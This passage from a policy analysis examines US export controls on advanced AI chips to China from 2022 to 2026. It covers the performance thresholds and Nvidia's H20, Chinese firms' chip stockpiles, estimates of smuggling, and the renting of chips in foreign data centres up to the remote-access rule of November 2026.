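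The new rule dropped the interconnect condition and kept the speed limit of 4,800. BIS renamed the speed measure total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more precisely, because exporters had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning. All four chips in the table above have a TPP of at least 4,992, so they all needed a licence, and Nvidia could no longer avoid the requirement by slowing their interconnects.

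BIS also wanted to prevent a different trick. If a rule limits only the speed of each chip, a manufacturer can offer smaller chips and the customer can buy more of them. The new rule therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area covers the chip's logic circuits but not the separate memory that manufacturers often put in the same package. For the A100, the performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. If Nvidia cut that design in half, the resulting chip would have a TPP of 2,496, well below the speed limit, and an area of 413 square millimetres, but its density would still be 6.04. BIS set the density threshold at 5.92, just below the A100's value, as Rhodium Group notes. Mounting both halves on one circuit board wouldn't help either, because exporters have to add up the performance of all the chips on a board, according to CSET, a research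 centre at Georgetown University.

For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the two measures produce three classes:

| Export to China | TPP and performance density |
|---|---|
| Licence required, with a presumption of denial | TPP of 4,800 or more, at any density; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Seller must notify BIS and wait 25 days for a decision | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and density of 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 to 5.92 |
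| Free under this rule | Anything lower |

Chips not meant for data centres, such as gaming cards, fall into the notification class if their TPP is 4,800 or more and are otherwise unrestricted. The RTX 4090 falls into this class. The rules thus test a chip's purpose separately, where the interconnect condition had been a poor test of it. According to CSET, officials decide whether a product is a data centre chip by looking at whether it has features that only a data centre needs and how the company advertises it.

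The test also covered products that the industry had expected to be exempt. Suppliers in Taiwan had heard rumours of a ban on the A800 and H800 and, according to Patel and colleagues, had planned to ship Nvidia's L40S to China instead. The L40S now needed a licence too, as did Intel's Gaudi2 and AMD's MI250X and MI300. The much weaker L4 also needed one because of its density.

Patel and colleagues were too pessimistic in concluding that Nvidia could not get around these limits even with a completely new design, and would have to go back to something like the V100. A chip as large as the A100 falls outside the limits if its TPP is below 2,400, because its density is then below 2.91. Such a chip can perform almost 150 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a little less than half the A100's speed, with no restriction on link speed. Within months, Nvidia had designed the H20 to come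 just under that threshold, with a TPP of about 2,370.

### Chinese companies outside China

The 2022 rule had applied to chips that went to China or Macau, so a Chinese company that wasn't on a blacklist could still buy H100s for a data centre in another country. BIS wrote that it had seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

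The 2023 rule dealt with the purchases in two ways. It extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. For the rest of the world, it required a licence if the buyer or user, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to CSET, BIS had never before used the location of a company's headquarters to prevent evasion of its controls.

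In CSET's examples, an application to send H100s to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would probably fail, while the same application for a French cloud company's subsidiary there would probably succeed. BIS would decide case by case for a Tencent subsidiary in Germany. The new provisions covered ownership of the chips, so Chinese companies could still rent them from a foreign cloud provider.

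### The last weeks of legal sales

The new rule was to take effect on 17 November 2023, 30 days after its publication. According to the Wall Street Journal, Nvidia tried to bring forward some of the deliveries due in 2024 during that period. But on 23 October, less than a week after publication, the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to its data centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) lists the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S among them. Legal sales of the A800 and H800 to China therefore ended 25 days before the rule was due to take effect.

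In a securities filing on the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) wrote that worldwide demand for its products was so strong that it expected no meaningful effect on its results in the near term. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, repeated this a week later when the government brought the date forward, as Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported. The claim is credible because Nvidia could not make enough chips to satisfy its customers in 2023, so it could sell the chips set aside for China to other buyers. Similarly, CSIS concludes that every AI chip that went to China in the preceding year was one that a customer elsewhere, most likely in the United States, did not get.

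Nvidia warned in the October filing that, in the longer term, the licence requirement might delay the development of new products and force the company to move some operations out of the affected countries. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had suggested in May that losing Chinese customers would reduce the need for the chip factories the United States was trying to build.

### Why it took a year

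The second rule came a year and ten days after the first. Rhodium Group was impressed that a regulator had recognised the weakness of its thresholds and substantially revised them in that time. CSIS is more critical because, by its account, the government had known about the problem for most of the year. The revision was quick by the usual standards of rulemaking, but the pace of Nvidia's sales to China, which averaged about $750 million a month, is a more relevant standard for judging the controls.

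BIS spent part of the time on procedure. When it published the 2022 rule, it invited comments until 12 December, including on whether the rule should cover a broader or different range of chips. It received 43 responses on 78 topics and worked on the new thresholds with its technical advisers. Setting those thresholds was also harder than it looks in hindsight. CSET points out that simply lowering the speed limit to 1,600, to catch smaller data centre chips, would also have covered gaming cards and discontinued products that nobody wanted to control.

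The government could have stopped the A800 and H800 without any of this. Both chips exceeded the existing speed limit, so removing the interconnect condition and exempting gaming cards would have been enough. The government could also act against a single company without a new rule. It had stopped Nvidia's sales of the A100 with a letter in August 2022, and it brought forward the ban on the A800 and H800 with a similar notice in October 2023, both effective immediately. There may have been diplomatic or legal reasons not to send such a letter in early 2023, but BIS does not mention any in its account of the new rule.

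The consequences were greatest for the H800, which Nvidia released in spring 2023, months after officials had reportedly understood the flaw. If officials had fixed it that winter, Chinese companies would have had some A800s but no legal H800s.

Because the ban took so long to arrive, buyers also had warning of it. Patel and colleagues call it "long-rumored" and had expected it in the last quarter of 2023. The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese companies were rushing to buy chips. In 2022, BIS had considered six months' notice too long because buyers might stockpile, and buyers of the A800 had about eleven months.

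## Chip supply in China after October 2023

From 23 October 2023, Chinese companies could no longer legally buy A800s or H800s, but they kept the ones they had. Within a month, executives at Tencent, Baidu and the start-up 01.AI told investors or reporters how long their chips would last. Alibaba cited the new controls when it cancelled a plan to spin off its cloud business. None of the four disclosed how many chips it owned.

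### What companies said they had

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, sounded the most confident. Asked about the controls during the company's 15 November earnings call, transcribed in Alpha Spread's *Tencent Holdings Ltd*, its president, Martin Lau, said Tencent had been the first to order the H800 and had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China. He expected this stock to be enough for "at least a couple more generations" of Hunyuan, Tencent's language model.

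Tencent's accounts make this plausible. Its operating capital spending was 6.6 billion yuan (about $900 million) in the third quarter of 2023, more than five times as much as a year earlier. The company attributed the increase to GPUs and servers.

Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, was a little more cautious on 21 November. According to StatementDog's transcript, *百度 (BIDU) 2023 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, he said Baidu's chip reserve would allow it to keep improving its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, "for the next year or 2". TechNode (2023) reported this as "up to two years". Li also said that difficulty getting the most advanced chips would inevitably affect the pace of AI development in China in the long run.

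Li also saw an advantage for Baidu. In October it had launched ERNIE 4.0, which he called a GPT-4-level model, using chips it already had. He expected the export controls to discourage customers from training their own models, so they would pay to use Baidu's.

01.AI had much less money. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, began assembling the team in March 2023, and the company started buying chips early that year, partly with money borrowed from his investment firm, Sinovation Ventures. "We basically bet the farm", he told Bloomberg, in an interview reprinted in The Edge Singapore as *AI pioneer Kai-Fu Lee builds US$1 bil startup in eight months*. The best-known figure for 01.AI's stock, about 18 months of supply, comes from a Bloomberg television interview (Nunwick 2023, in *Signal*). Counted from November 2023, that supply would have lasted until about May 2025.

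In its *Announcement of the September Quarter 2023 Results* (2023), a stock exchange filing of 16 November, Alibaba warned that the new controls might "materially and adversely affect" its cloud business's ability to offer services and fulfil existing contracts. Because of this uncertainty, the company dropped its plan for a full spin-off of the business.

Morningstar, an investment research firm, doubted that the controls were the whole reason, since Alibaba should already have taken such a ban into account. The objection is fair, because the industry had expected the ban for months. The cloud business's revenue had grown by only 2% over the year, which would have made the business harder to sell to investors even without the controls.

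Executives have a reason to tell shareholders that they are well supplied, and Alibaba had a reason to blame Washington for an unpopular decision. But the statements conflict less than they seem to. Lau admitted that the ban would affect Tencent's ability to rent out AI chips through its cloud service, the business Alibaba was worried about. A company can train its own models for years on the chips it has, but a cloud company needs more chips whenever customers want more computing power.

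### How a stock of chips runs down

AI chips can work for years, and the A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021 were still training models in 2024, so Lee's "18-month supply" does not mean that the chips would be used up in 18 months. Shilov's *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban* suggests Lee meant that 01.AI could carry out its plans for about a year and a half before it needed more chips. Shilov notes that the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large the company's models would become and how many chips they would need.

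On that reading, the figure depends on how fast a company's needs grow. CSIS cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the computing resources behind AI models have been growing 4.6-fold a year. If a lab wants to keep up with that rate, the stock it needs after t years is

stock needed = computing power in use today × 4.6ᵗ

Growing 4.6-fold a year means growing about tenfold in 18 months (4.6¹·⁵), so a lab with an 18-month supply in this sense would own about ten times as much computing power as it was using in November 2023. For Baidu's "year or 2", the factor would be between 4.6 and 21. A start-up that had just borrowed money to buy chips is unlikely to have left nine-tenths of them idle, so Lee was probably planning for slower growth.

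After the period ends, the lab can keep training models of the same size and even improve them, because according to the same estimate, better methods make a given amount of computing power three times as effective each year. After two years, a fixed stock of chips could do what had originally required nine times as many. GPT-4-class models therefore get easier for the lab to train each year, but it falls further behind the leading models. A competitor that also increased its computing power 4.6-fold a year would have gained a factor of about 190 over the same two years, putting it about 21 times ahead.

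Serving users also requires chips. Running a finished model (inference) takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, inference has therefore used as much arithmetic as training once the model has processed 30 trillion tokens for users. Ten million people using 10,000 tokens a day each would reach that point in 300 days, and 100 million people in 30. If a company can't buy more chips, a popular chatbot leaves fewer for training its next model.

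Tencent's Lau told analysts that the company would try to move much of its inference to slower chips and keep the fast ones for training. Its chief financial officer, John Lo, expected operating capital spending to stay at 3% to 3.5% of revenue in 2024, plus another 1% if Tencent could get more GPUs. At Tencent's late-2023 revenue, that extra 1% was about 6 billion yuan (roughly $850 million) a year. The company was willing to spend that money on chips but did not expect to be able to.

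On a later earnings call, Lau again said that Tencent had enough GPUs for its own use (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*). But the company was putting its own needs ahead of renting chips out, and he said cloud revenue would have grown faster without the shortage.

A company can also get more out of its chips with better software. Li said that Baidu had cut the cost of inference for ERNIE Bot by 98% between March and November 2023, so the same hardware could answer about 50 times as many queries. The gain was unusually large, probably because the March version was a hurried first release, and few companies could repeat it every year. Even so, chip counts alone are a poor guide to how many users a company can serve.

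### The H20

From early 2024, Chinese companies could legally buy the H20, which Nvidia designed to fall just within the 2023 rule. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, and its performance density is low enough only because that area is so large. If a chip smaller than about 740 square millimetres had the same speed, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before each export. To satisfy the rule, Nvidia gave up most of the speed that such a large and expensive chip could have offered.

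The H20 is a poor chip for training. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the American think tank RAND, puts the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times the H20's, so a lab needs nearly seven times as many H20s for the same training run, plus the servers, electricity and network connections to run them.

The H20 is much better at inference than its arithmetic speed suggests, because a language model produces its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 can read about 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The 2023 rule doesn't limit memory speed, so Nvidia could use faster memory.

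The effect is easy to calculate for Yi-34B, the model that 01.AI released in November 2023. It has 34 billion parameters, which take up 68 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers and so fit on one chip:

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for one user, limited by memory speed | 59 | 49 |
| Tokens per second for all users together, limited by arithmetic | about 2,200 | about 14,500 |
| Memory left for users' conversations (GB) | 28 | 12 |

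With one user, the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100. IFP gives the same advantage for inference in general, but it does not hold for all inference. When a chip serves many people at once, it can use each parameter it reads for all of them, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users, if their conversations fit in the memory left after loading the model, which is smaller on the H100. Companies that run large models across many chips can serve that many users at once, so they lose more by using H20s.

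Inference is also part of developing new models. Labs use finished models to write training data for new ones, and in reinforcement learning a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. IFP argues that the controls were written when inference played little part in development, and proposes adding memory speed to the measures in the rules. This use of inference matters less for the GPT-4-class models of 2024 than for the "reasoning" models that followed, which learned largely from their own answers.

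The available figures for Nvidia's H20 sales to China do not separate 2024 from early 2025. IFP estimates that China had roughly 1 million H20s by April 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, gives a higher figure of almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. At 0.15 H100-equivalents per H20, that is nearly 1.5 million H20s. If Nvidia sold them at an even rate from early 2024 until April 2025, between 750,000 and 1.1 million reached China in 2024, equivalent to 110,000 to 165,000 H100s.

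In theory, a million H20s could perform more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size at once. But the 2022 restrictions on supercomputers still applied to the H20, and IFP calculates that they prohibited clusters of more than about 2,700 H20s in one place. A cluster of that size would have taken over four years to train GPT-4 and about 19 months to train Qwen2.5 72B. IFP believes that Chinese companies, including Tencent, very likely built larger clusters anyway.

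Chinese chips were a weaker alternative. According to IFP, Huawei's 910C reportedly reaches about 60% of the H100's performance at inference, and Huawei could make only a limited number because it relied on stockpiled foreign components.

### Direct sales after 2024

In April 2025, the US government stopped sales of the H20, telling Nvidia that buyers would use the chips in supercomputers. IFP had argued shortly before that the exports were probably illegal for the same reason. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had by then ordered about 1.3 million more H20s for $16 billion. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip, and Epoch AI notes that sales did not resume.

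In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for chips such as the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory, case by case instead of presuming denial. The chips went through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*). In July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

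ByteDance and Tencent received H200s too late to affect the models of 2024. The first arrived in August, once China had issued import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. In November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping such chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

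### Smuggled chips

Some Chinese buyers continued to get H100s and A100s despite the ban. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a US House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that large operations were under way by early 2024. In mid-2024, The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Several cases listed by Epoch AI imply a resale price of around $50,000 per chip, including servers. At that price, the eight networks had handled at least 16,000 H100s.

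Only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

Epoch AI estimates that the total through 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways, using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times, each time picking a random value from a plausible range for every uncertain number. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

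One calculation starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then made two main adjustments:

- Some allegations are false or exaggerated, or the chips never reached China. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, with further allowances for individual cases.
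- Investigators and journalists miss many shipments. Epoch AI assumes that they detect about a quarter, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

Multiplying 282,000 by 0.8 and dividing by 0.25 gives about 900,000. Epoch AI's median for this method is only 530,000, partly because Epoch AI is cautious about the two largest cases.

The other calculation starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers are therefore easier to find. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could range from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers obtain without a dealer. The median result is 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI averages the two results, giving more weight to the first.

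The agreement between the two methods is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because they rely on some of the same press investigations and share a few cases. The similarity to CNAS's estimate is not independent confirmation either, since Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and their sales from CNAS. The detection rate matters most, and Epoch AI based it partly on experience with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

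Only about a quarter of the 660,000 falls in 2024. Epoch AI gives these figures for that year, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | CNAS | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |

Even the 2024 figure has less direct evidence behind it than the total. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged H100-equivalents. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres, according to press reports, hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Both cases include large numbers of B200s, which are a generation newer than the H100 and came too late to train the models of 2024. The other ten cases total only about 28,000 H100-equivalents.

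Epoch AI assumes that chip smuggling into China grew during 2024 in line with H100 production, which puts about 41% of the year's total, or 65,000 H100-equivalents, in the first half. It has no estimate for 2023 but cites a CNAS analysis from late that year, which suggested that volumes were still fairly low.

The median estimate for 2024 is similar to the combined speed of the H20s that Nvidia sold legally that year, and H100s are much better for training. But the H100s went to many buyers. One seller told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, far fewer than a large training run requires, although another seller described a single order of 2,000. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of Qwen2.5 72B's in under four months, so one unrecorded purchase could be enough to train a GPT-4-class model.

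Smuggling makes it harder to establish which chips a lab used. The H100 and H800 have the same arithmetic speed, so a lab could train on smuggled H100s and report a plausible number of H800 GPU-hours. CSIS points out that a Chinese lab with H100s in its own data centre would have a reason to hide them, since disclosing them would mean admitting to a breach of US law. A lab's own account of its hardware is therefore more reliable for a model trained in 2023, when there was probably little smuggling, than for one trained in late 2024.

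## Renting chips in data centres abroad

After October 2022, a Chinese lab could use H100s without smuggling them by renting them in a data centre outside China, sending its programs and data over the network, and downloading the finished model. US export controls did not restrict such deals until 19 November 2026. Evidence from 2023 and 2024 shows that Chinese organisations rented banned chips, but it does not connect any named Chinese model of those years with chips rented abroad.

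### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that someone ships or hands over. A rented chip stays in its data centre, and the cloud company still owns it. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network falls outside the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

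CSET worked through the consequences in spring 2023. BIS regarded the customer of a cloud service, not the provider, as the exporter. The provider therefore needed no licence, and no rule obliged it to find out where its customers were or which chips they used. The location of the data centre mattered only for who could buy the chips in it:

- In China, nobody could install newly imported A100s or H100s, not even an American cloud company. Owners of chips that were already there could rent them out.
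- In the United States, even a Chinese cloud company could buy H100s, for instance for a data centre in Virginia, because a sale inside the country is not an export.
- In other countries, Chinese companies could buy the chips freely until October 2023, and only rent them after that.

Some Chinese companies evidently remained unsure about the rules on purchases abroad, or hoped for a lenient reading of them. BIS issued new guidance in mid-2026, which lawyers considered more a clarification than a new restriction, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026).

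BIS had ways to restrict renting. It can prohibit "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, from supporting certain activities abroad, and CSET thought it could arguably extend this to selling cloud services. CSET advised against doing so because foreign cloud companies could have taken Americans off their China sales teams, and American providers would have been liable only if BIS could show that they knew who was using the chips. BIS could also have attached conditions to its licences for chip exports to foreign data centres. It had not historically used that power, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

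### Renting inside China

In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a partly state-owned voice recognition company, was renting A100s. The United States had blacklisted iFlytek in 2019 for its role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, according to CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, so the company could not buy the chips itself. This was the first case to draw wide attention to cloud access, though it probably did not involve a foreign data centre.

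The information came from two members of staff, according to Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. ForkLog's *Media: Chinese AI firms sidestep export controls via cloud computing* reports that iFlytek employees told the newspaper that renting was expensive but that long-term use was equivalent to ownership. They also said that the company trained on other companies' clusters. This is direct testimony of training, but the published summaries don't state the number of chips or name a model. CSET noted that the reporting contained no evidence that the cloud provider was outside China.

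The same Financial Times report described AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud company whose founders had worked for Nvidia and Alibaba's cloud business. It charged $10 an hour for eight A100s, according to Techzine's *Chinese AI companies avoid US sanctions by using cloud services*. *Loopholes help Chinese companies get US chips* reports that AI-Galaxy bought its chips before the ban. Its customers were therefore using part of China's existing stock of A100s, so adding these rentals to that stock when estimating the country's computing power would count the same chips twice.

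Renting A100s later became cheaper in China than in the United States. The Financial Times found in 2024 that Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Chinese customers satisfied with A100s therefore had no financial reason to rent abroad. Foreign clouds were more attractive to those who wanted H100s, or more chips in one place than a domestic provider could offer.

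### Renting from American cloud companies

In the most important report of this kind, The Information said in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from the American cloud company Oracle for use in the United States. The trade publication DCD summarised the story but could not confirm it independently. Two people familiar with the matter said that the state-owned operator China Telecom had sought similar arrangements with other providers. A separate source said that Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about setting up their own data centres in the United States.

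ByteDance is the Chinese lab most likely to have trained a large model on rented foreign chips in this period, because it had the money and an ambitious language model programme. But DCD's account does not give the number of chips or name a model. ByteDance also needs a great deal of computing power for TikTok's recommendations, so although the Oracle deal is good evidence that it had access to the chips, it is weak evidence of how it used them.

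Microsoft and Google were also willing to rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China to Chinese companies, including AI start-ups, The Information reported, and numerous smaller providers in the United States, Europe and Asia did the same. Microsoft's offer included A100s and H100s, according to Microsoft employees familiar with the service cited in Heise's *Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from Google and Microsoft* (2024). A source on the Google side was confident that the company was complying with the export controls. These reports describe what was available for rent but do not identify any customer that trained a flagship model.

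For Amazon there are documents. Reuters reviewed more than 50 tenders that Chinese institutions had posted on public databases over about a year, and found at least 11 state-linked organisations that had sought restricted American technology through the cloud. The report, carried by Voice of America as VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, appeared in August 2024. A companion piece, Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud*, gives the details. Three of the organisations wanted to use American AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3, without renting chips as such. The other eight wanted computing power:

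| Organisation | What it sought | Sum (yuan) | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not given | A computing centre in Hefei; cloud provider unknown |
| Tsinghua University | 10 or more servers with eight A100s each | Almost 500,000 | Beijing Parallel Technology |
| Shenzhen University | Servers with A100s and H100s | 200,000 | Amazon, through an intermediary |
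| Southern University of Science and Technology | One server with eight A100s for four months | 196,000 | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology |
| Zhejiang Lab | Computing power for its language model GeoGPT | 184,000 | Amazon; the lab said it did not go ahead |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | Account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | 85,000 | Amazon, through an intermediary |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Account with access to A100s for three years | Not given | A company in Inner Mongolia |
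| China Coal Research Institute | Four servers with A100s | Not given | Unknown |

Tender documents are better evidence than anonymous sources for what an institution wanted and was prepared to pay, but they show much less about what happened afterwards. The Fujian college's entry was for a small sum. At $10 an hour for eight chips, 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) would have paid for 4,000 A100s for less than two and a half hours. Amazon said that most of the money was for skills training and that none of it paid for restricted chips.

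The five disclosed sums in the table total less than 1.2 million yuan, or about $163,000. At the same price, they would have bought 130,000 A100-hours. A training run the size of Qwen2.5 72B's takes about 17.6 million A100-hours at 40% utilisation, so the five sums combined would have covered less than 1% of it.

The USTC tender is the exception, because its 4,000 A100s could have completed a run of that size in about six months if they all stood in one well-connected cluster. The institute did not specify a purpose, however, and nothing in the documents links the chips to a known language model. The published details also omit the length of the rental. The supplier's name suggests a computing centre in Hefei, USTC's home city, so the chips may well have been in China.

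Reuters' list does not support Tan's claim that the 11 organisations are cases of Chinese access through clouds in third countries. Four of the tenders named Amazon and two named Microsoft, but they did not establish which country the servers were in. For the other five, the suppliers that Reuters could identify were all Chinese.

GeoGPT is the only Chinese language model that appears in any of these reports, and its developer said it had not made the purchase. The absence of other models is weak evidence that Chinese labs did not rent chips abroad, because outsiders can see little of what cloud customers do. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, and a Chinese lab has little to gain from advertising its dependence on an American supplier. Some Chinese model of 2024 may well have been trained partly on rented foreign chips, but the public evidence is too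 limited to identify which one.

### Leasing whole clusters in Southeast Asia

Renting a few servers by the hour is very different from leasing most of a data centre for years. The best-known leases of this kind are in Southeast Asia and date from 2025 or later.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre. Tan, who cites the report, also writes that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in the region to train their latest language models. Many Chinese customers there have reserved capacity on five- to seven-year contracts. Tencent made a similar deal in Japan in December 2025, paying $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips.

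Tan considers INF Tech's cluster large enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. That may be right for the frontier models of 2026, but GPT-4 took much less computation to train. If the chips were B200s, each with a peak of about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 2,300 of them could have completed a training run of GPT-4's size in about four months at 40% utilisation.

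These deals are the strongest evidence that Chinese companies train flagship models abroad, but they came too late to explain the models of 2023 and 2024. Investment in the region started earlier. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion for data centres since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Some Chinese labs may therefore have leased clusters there before 2025, although no public report names a model trained on one.

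### What renting costs a lab

At $10 an hour for eight chips, an A100 costs $1.25 per hour. At that rate, a training run the size of Qwen2.5 72B's would cost about $22 million, and one the size of GPT-4's, which took 43 to 60 million GPU-hours, would cost $54 million to $75 million. High-Flyer's whole cluster had cost roughly $15,000 per A100. Renting an A100 costs that much after 12,000 hours, or 500 days of continuous use.

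Renting is therefore cheaper for a single three-month run, even after adding the experiments that precede it, but a poor choice for a lab that keeps its chips busy for years. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the owner's electricity bill and any discount for large customers. A lab also has to find a provider with thousands of connected chips available at the same time, which was hard everywhere in 2023.

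Labs can move training data abroad fairly quickly. Judging from its training compute, Qwen2.5 72B was trained on about 18 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is 72 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in 16 hours. The finished model is 144 gigabytes and takes two minutes to transfer. However, distance rules out combining chips abroad with chips at home in one training run, so the rented cluster has to be large enough by itself.

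Chinese law was a more serious consideration. CSET said in 2023 that China's rules on sending data across borders encouraged companies to store data and train models at home, although it was not yet clear how the authorities would apply them. CSET expected that companies that went abroad might prefer data centres owned by Chinese cloud providers, which were more likely to remain under Chinese law. The October 2023 rule made that harder by restricting what those providers could buy.

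Labs that rent chips also depend on the cloud provider. DCD reported that two small American cloud companies refused to rent H100s to Chinese customers because doing so "seemed to go against the spirit" of the controls. American intelligence agencies can legally demand information about foreign customers from US providers, and Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries. Labs that rent chips, unlike those that own them, can also lose access as soon as the law changes.

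### Attempts to close the gap, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, the Commerce Department made its first formal proposal to regulate such rentals. The proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report to the government when one of them trained a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks. It would also have let the commerce secretary prohibit service to particular customers. The consultation ended in April, but the department had not issued a final rule by August.

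Even if adopted, the proposal would have had a limited effect on the cases above. It mainly imposed reporting requirements on American cloud companies, so a Malaysian or Indonesian operator could have carried on as before.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend the legal definition of exports to include remote access. BIS could then require licences for cloud services in the United States as well as abroad, and punish providers that break the rules. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2024 as part of a package of bills on China, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in January 2026.

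The bill's supporters argue that it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip while permitting the sale of its computing power. Tan lays out several objections:

- The United States can cut off cloud access only once, so it may prefer to save the threat for a time when Chinese AI is more dangerous.
- China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many high-tech products require.
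- Foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the cost of checking their customers.
- American intelligence agencies would lose a possible source of information about Chinese AI.

The argument about inconsistency is hard to rebut if the controls are meant to limit how much computing power Chinese labs can use. The objections are mostly about timing and side effects. The point about Chinese chips was also weak in the short term, since Tan himself notes that China was severely short of AI chips to export.

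In its last week, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have divided the world into tiers with different licence requirements for advanced chips, and it included limited steps against remote access. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Conditions for selling chips then began to restrict remote access. When BIS made case-by-case sales of H200s to China possible in January 2026, it required buyers to screen their remote users and keep out prohibited ones, according to the Federal Register. BIS reviewed remote access in August. In early November, Nvidia reportedly told its cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

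### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US government made public the first general restriction on renting chips to Chinese companies, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

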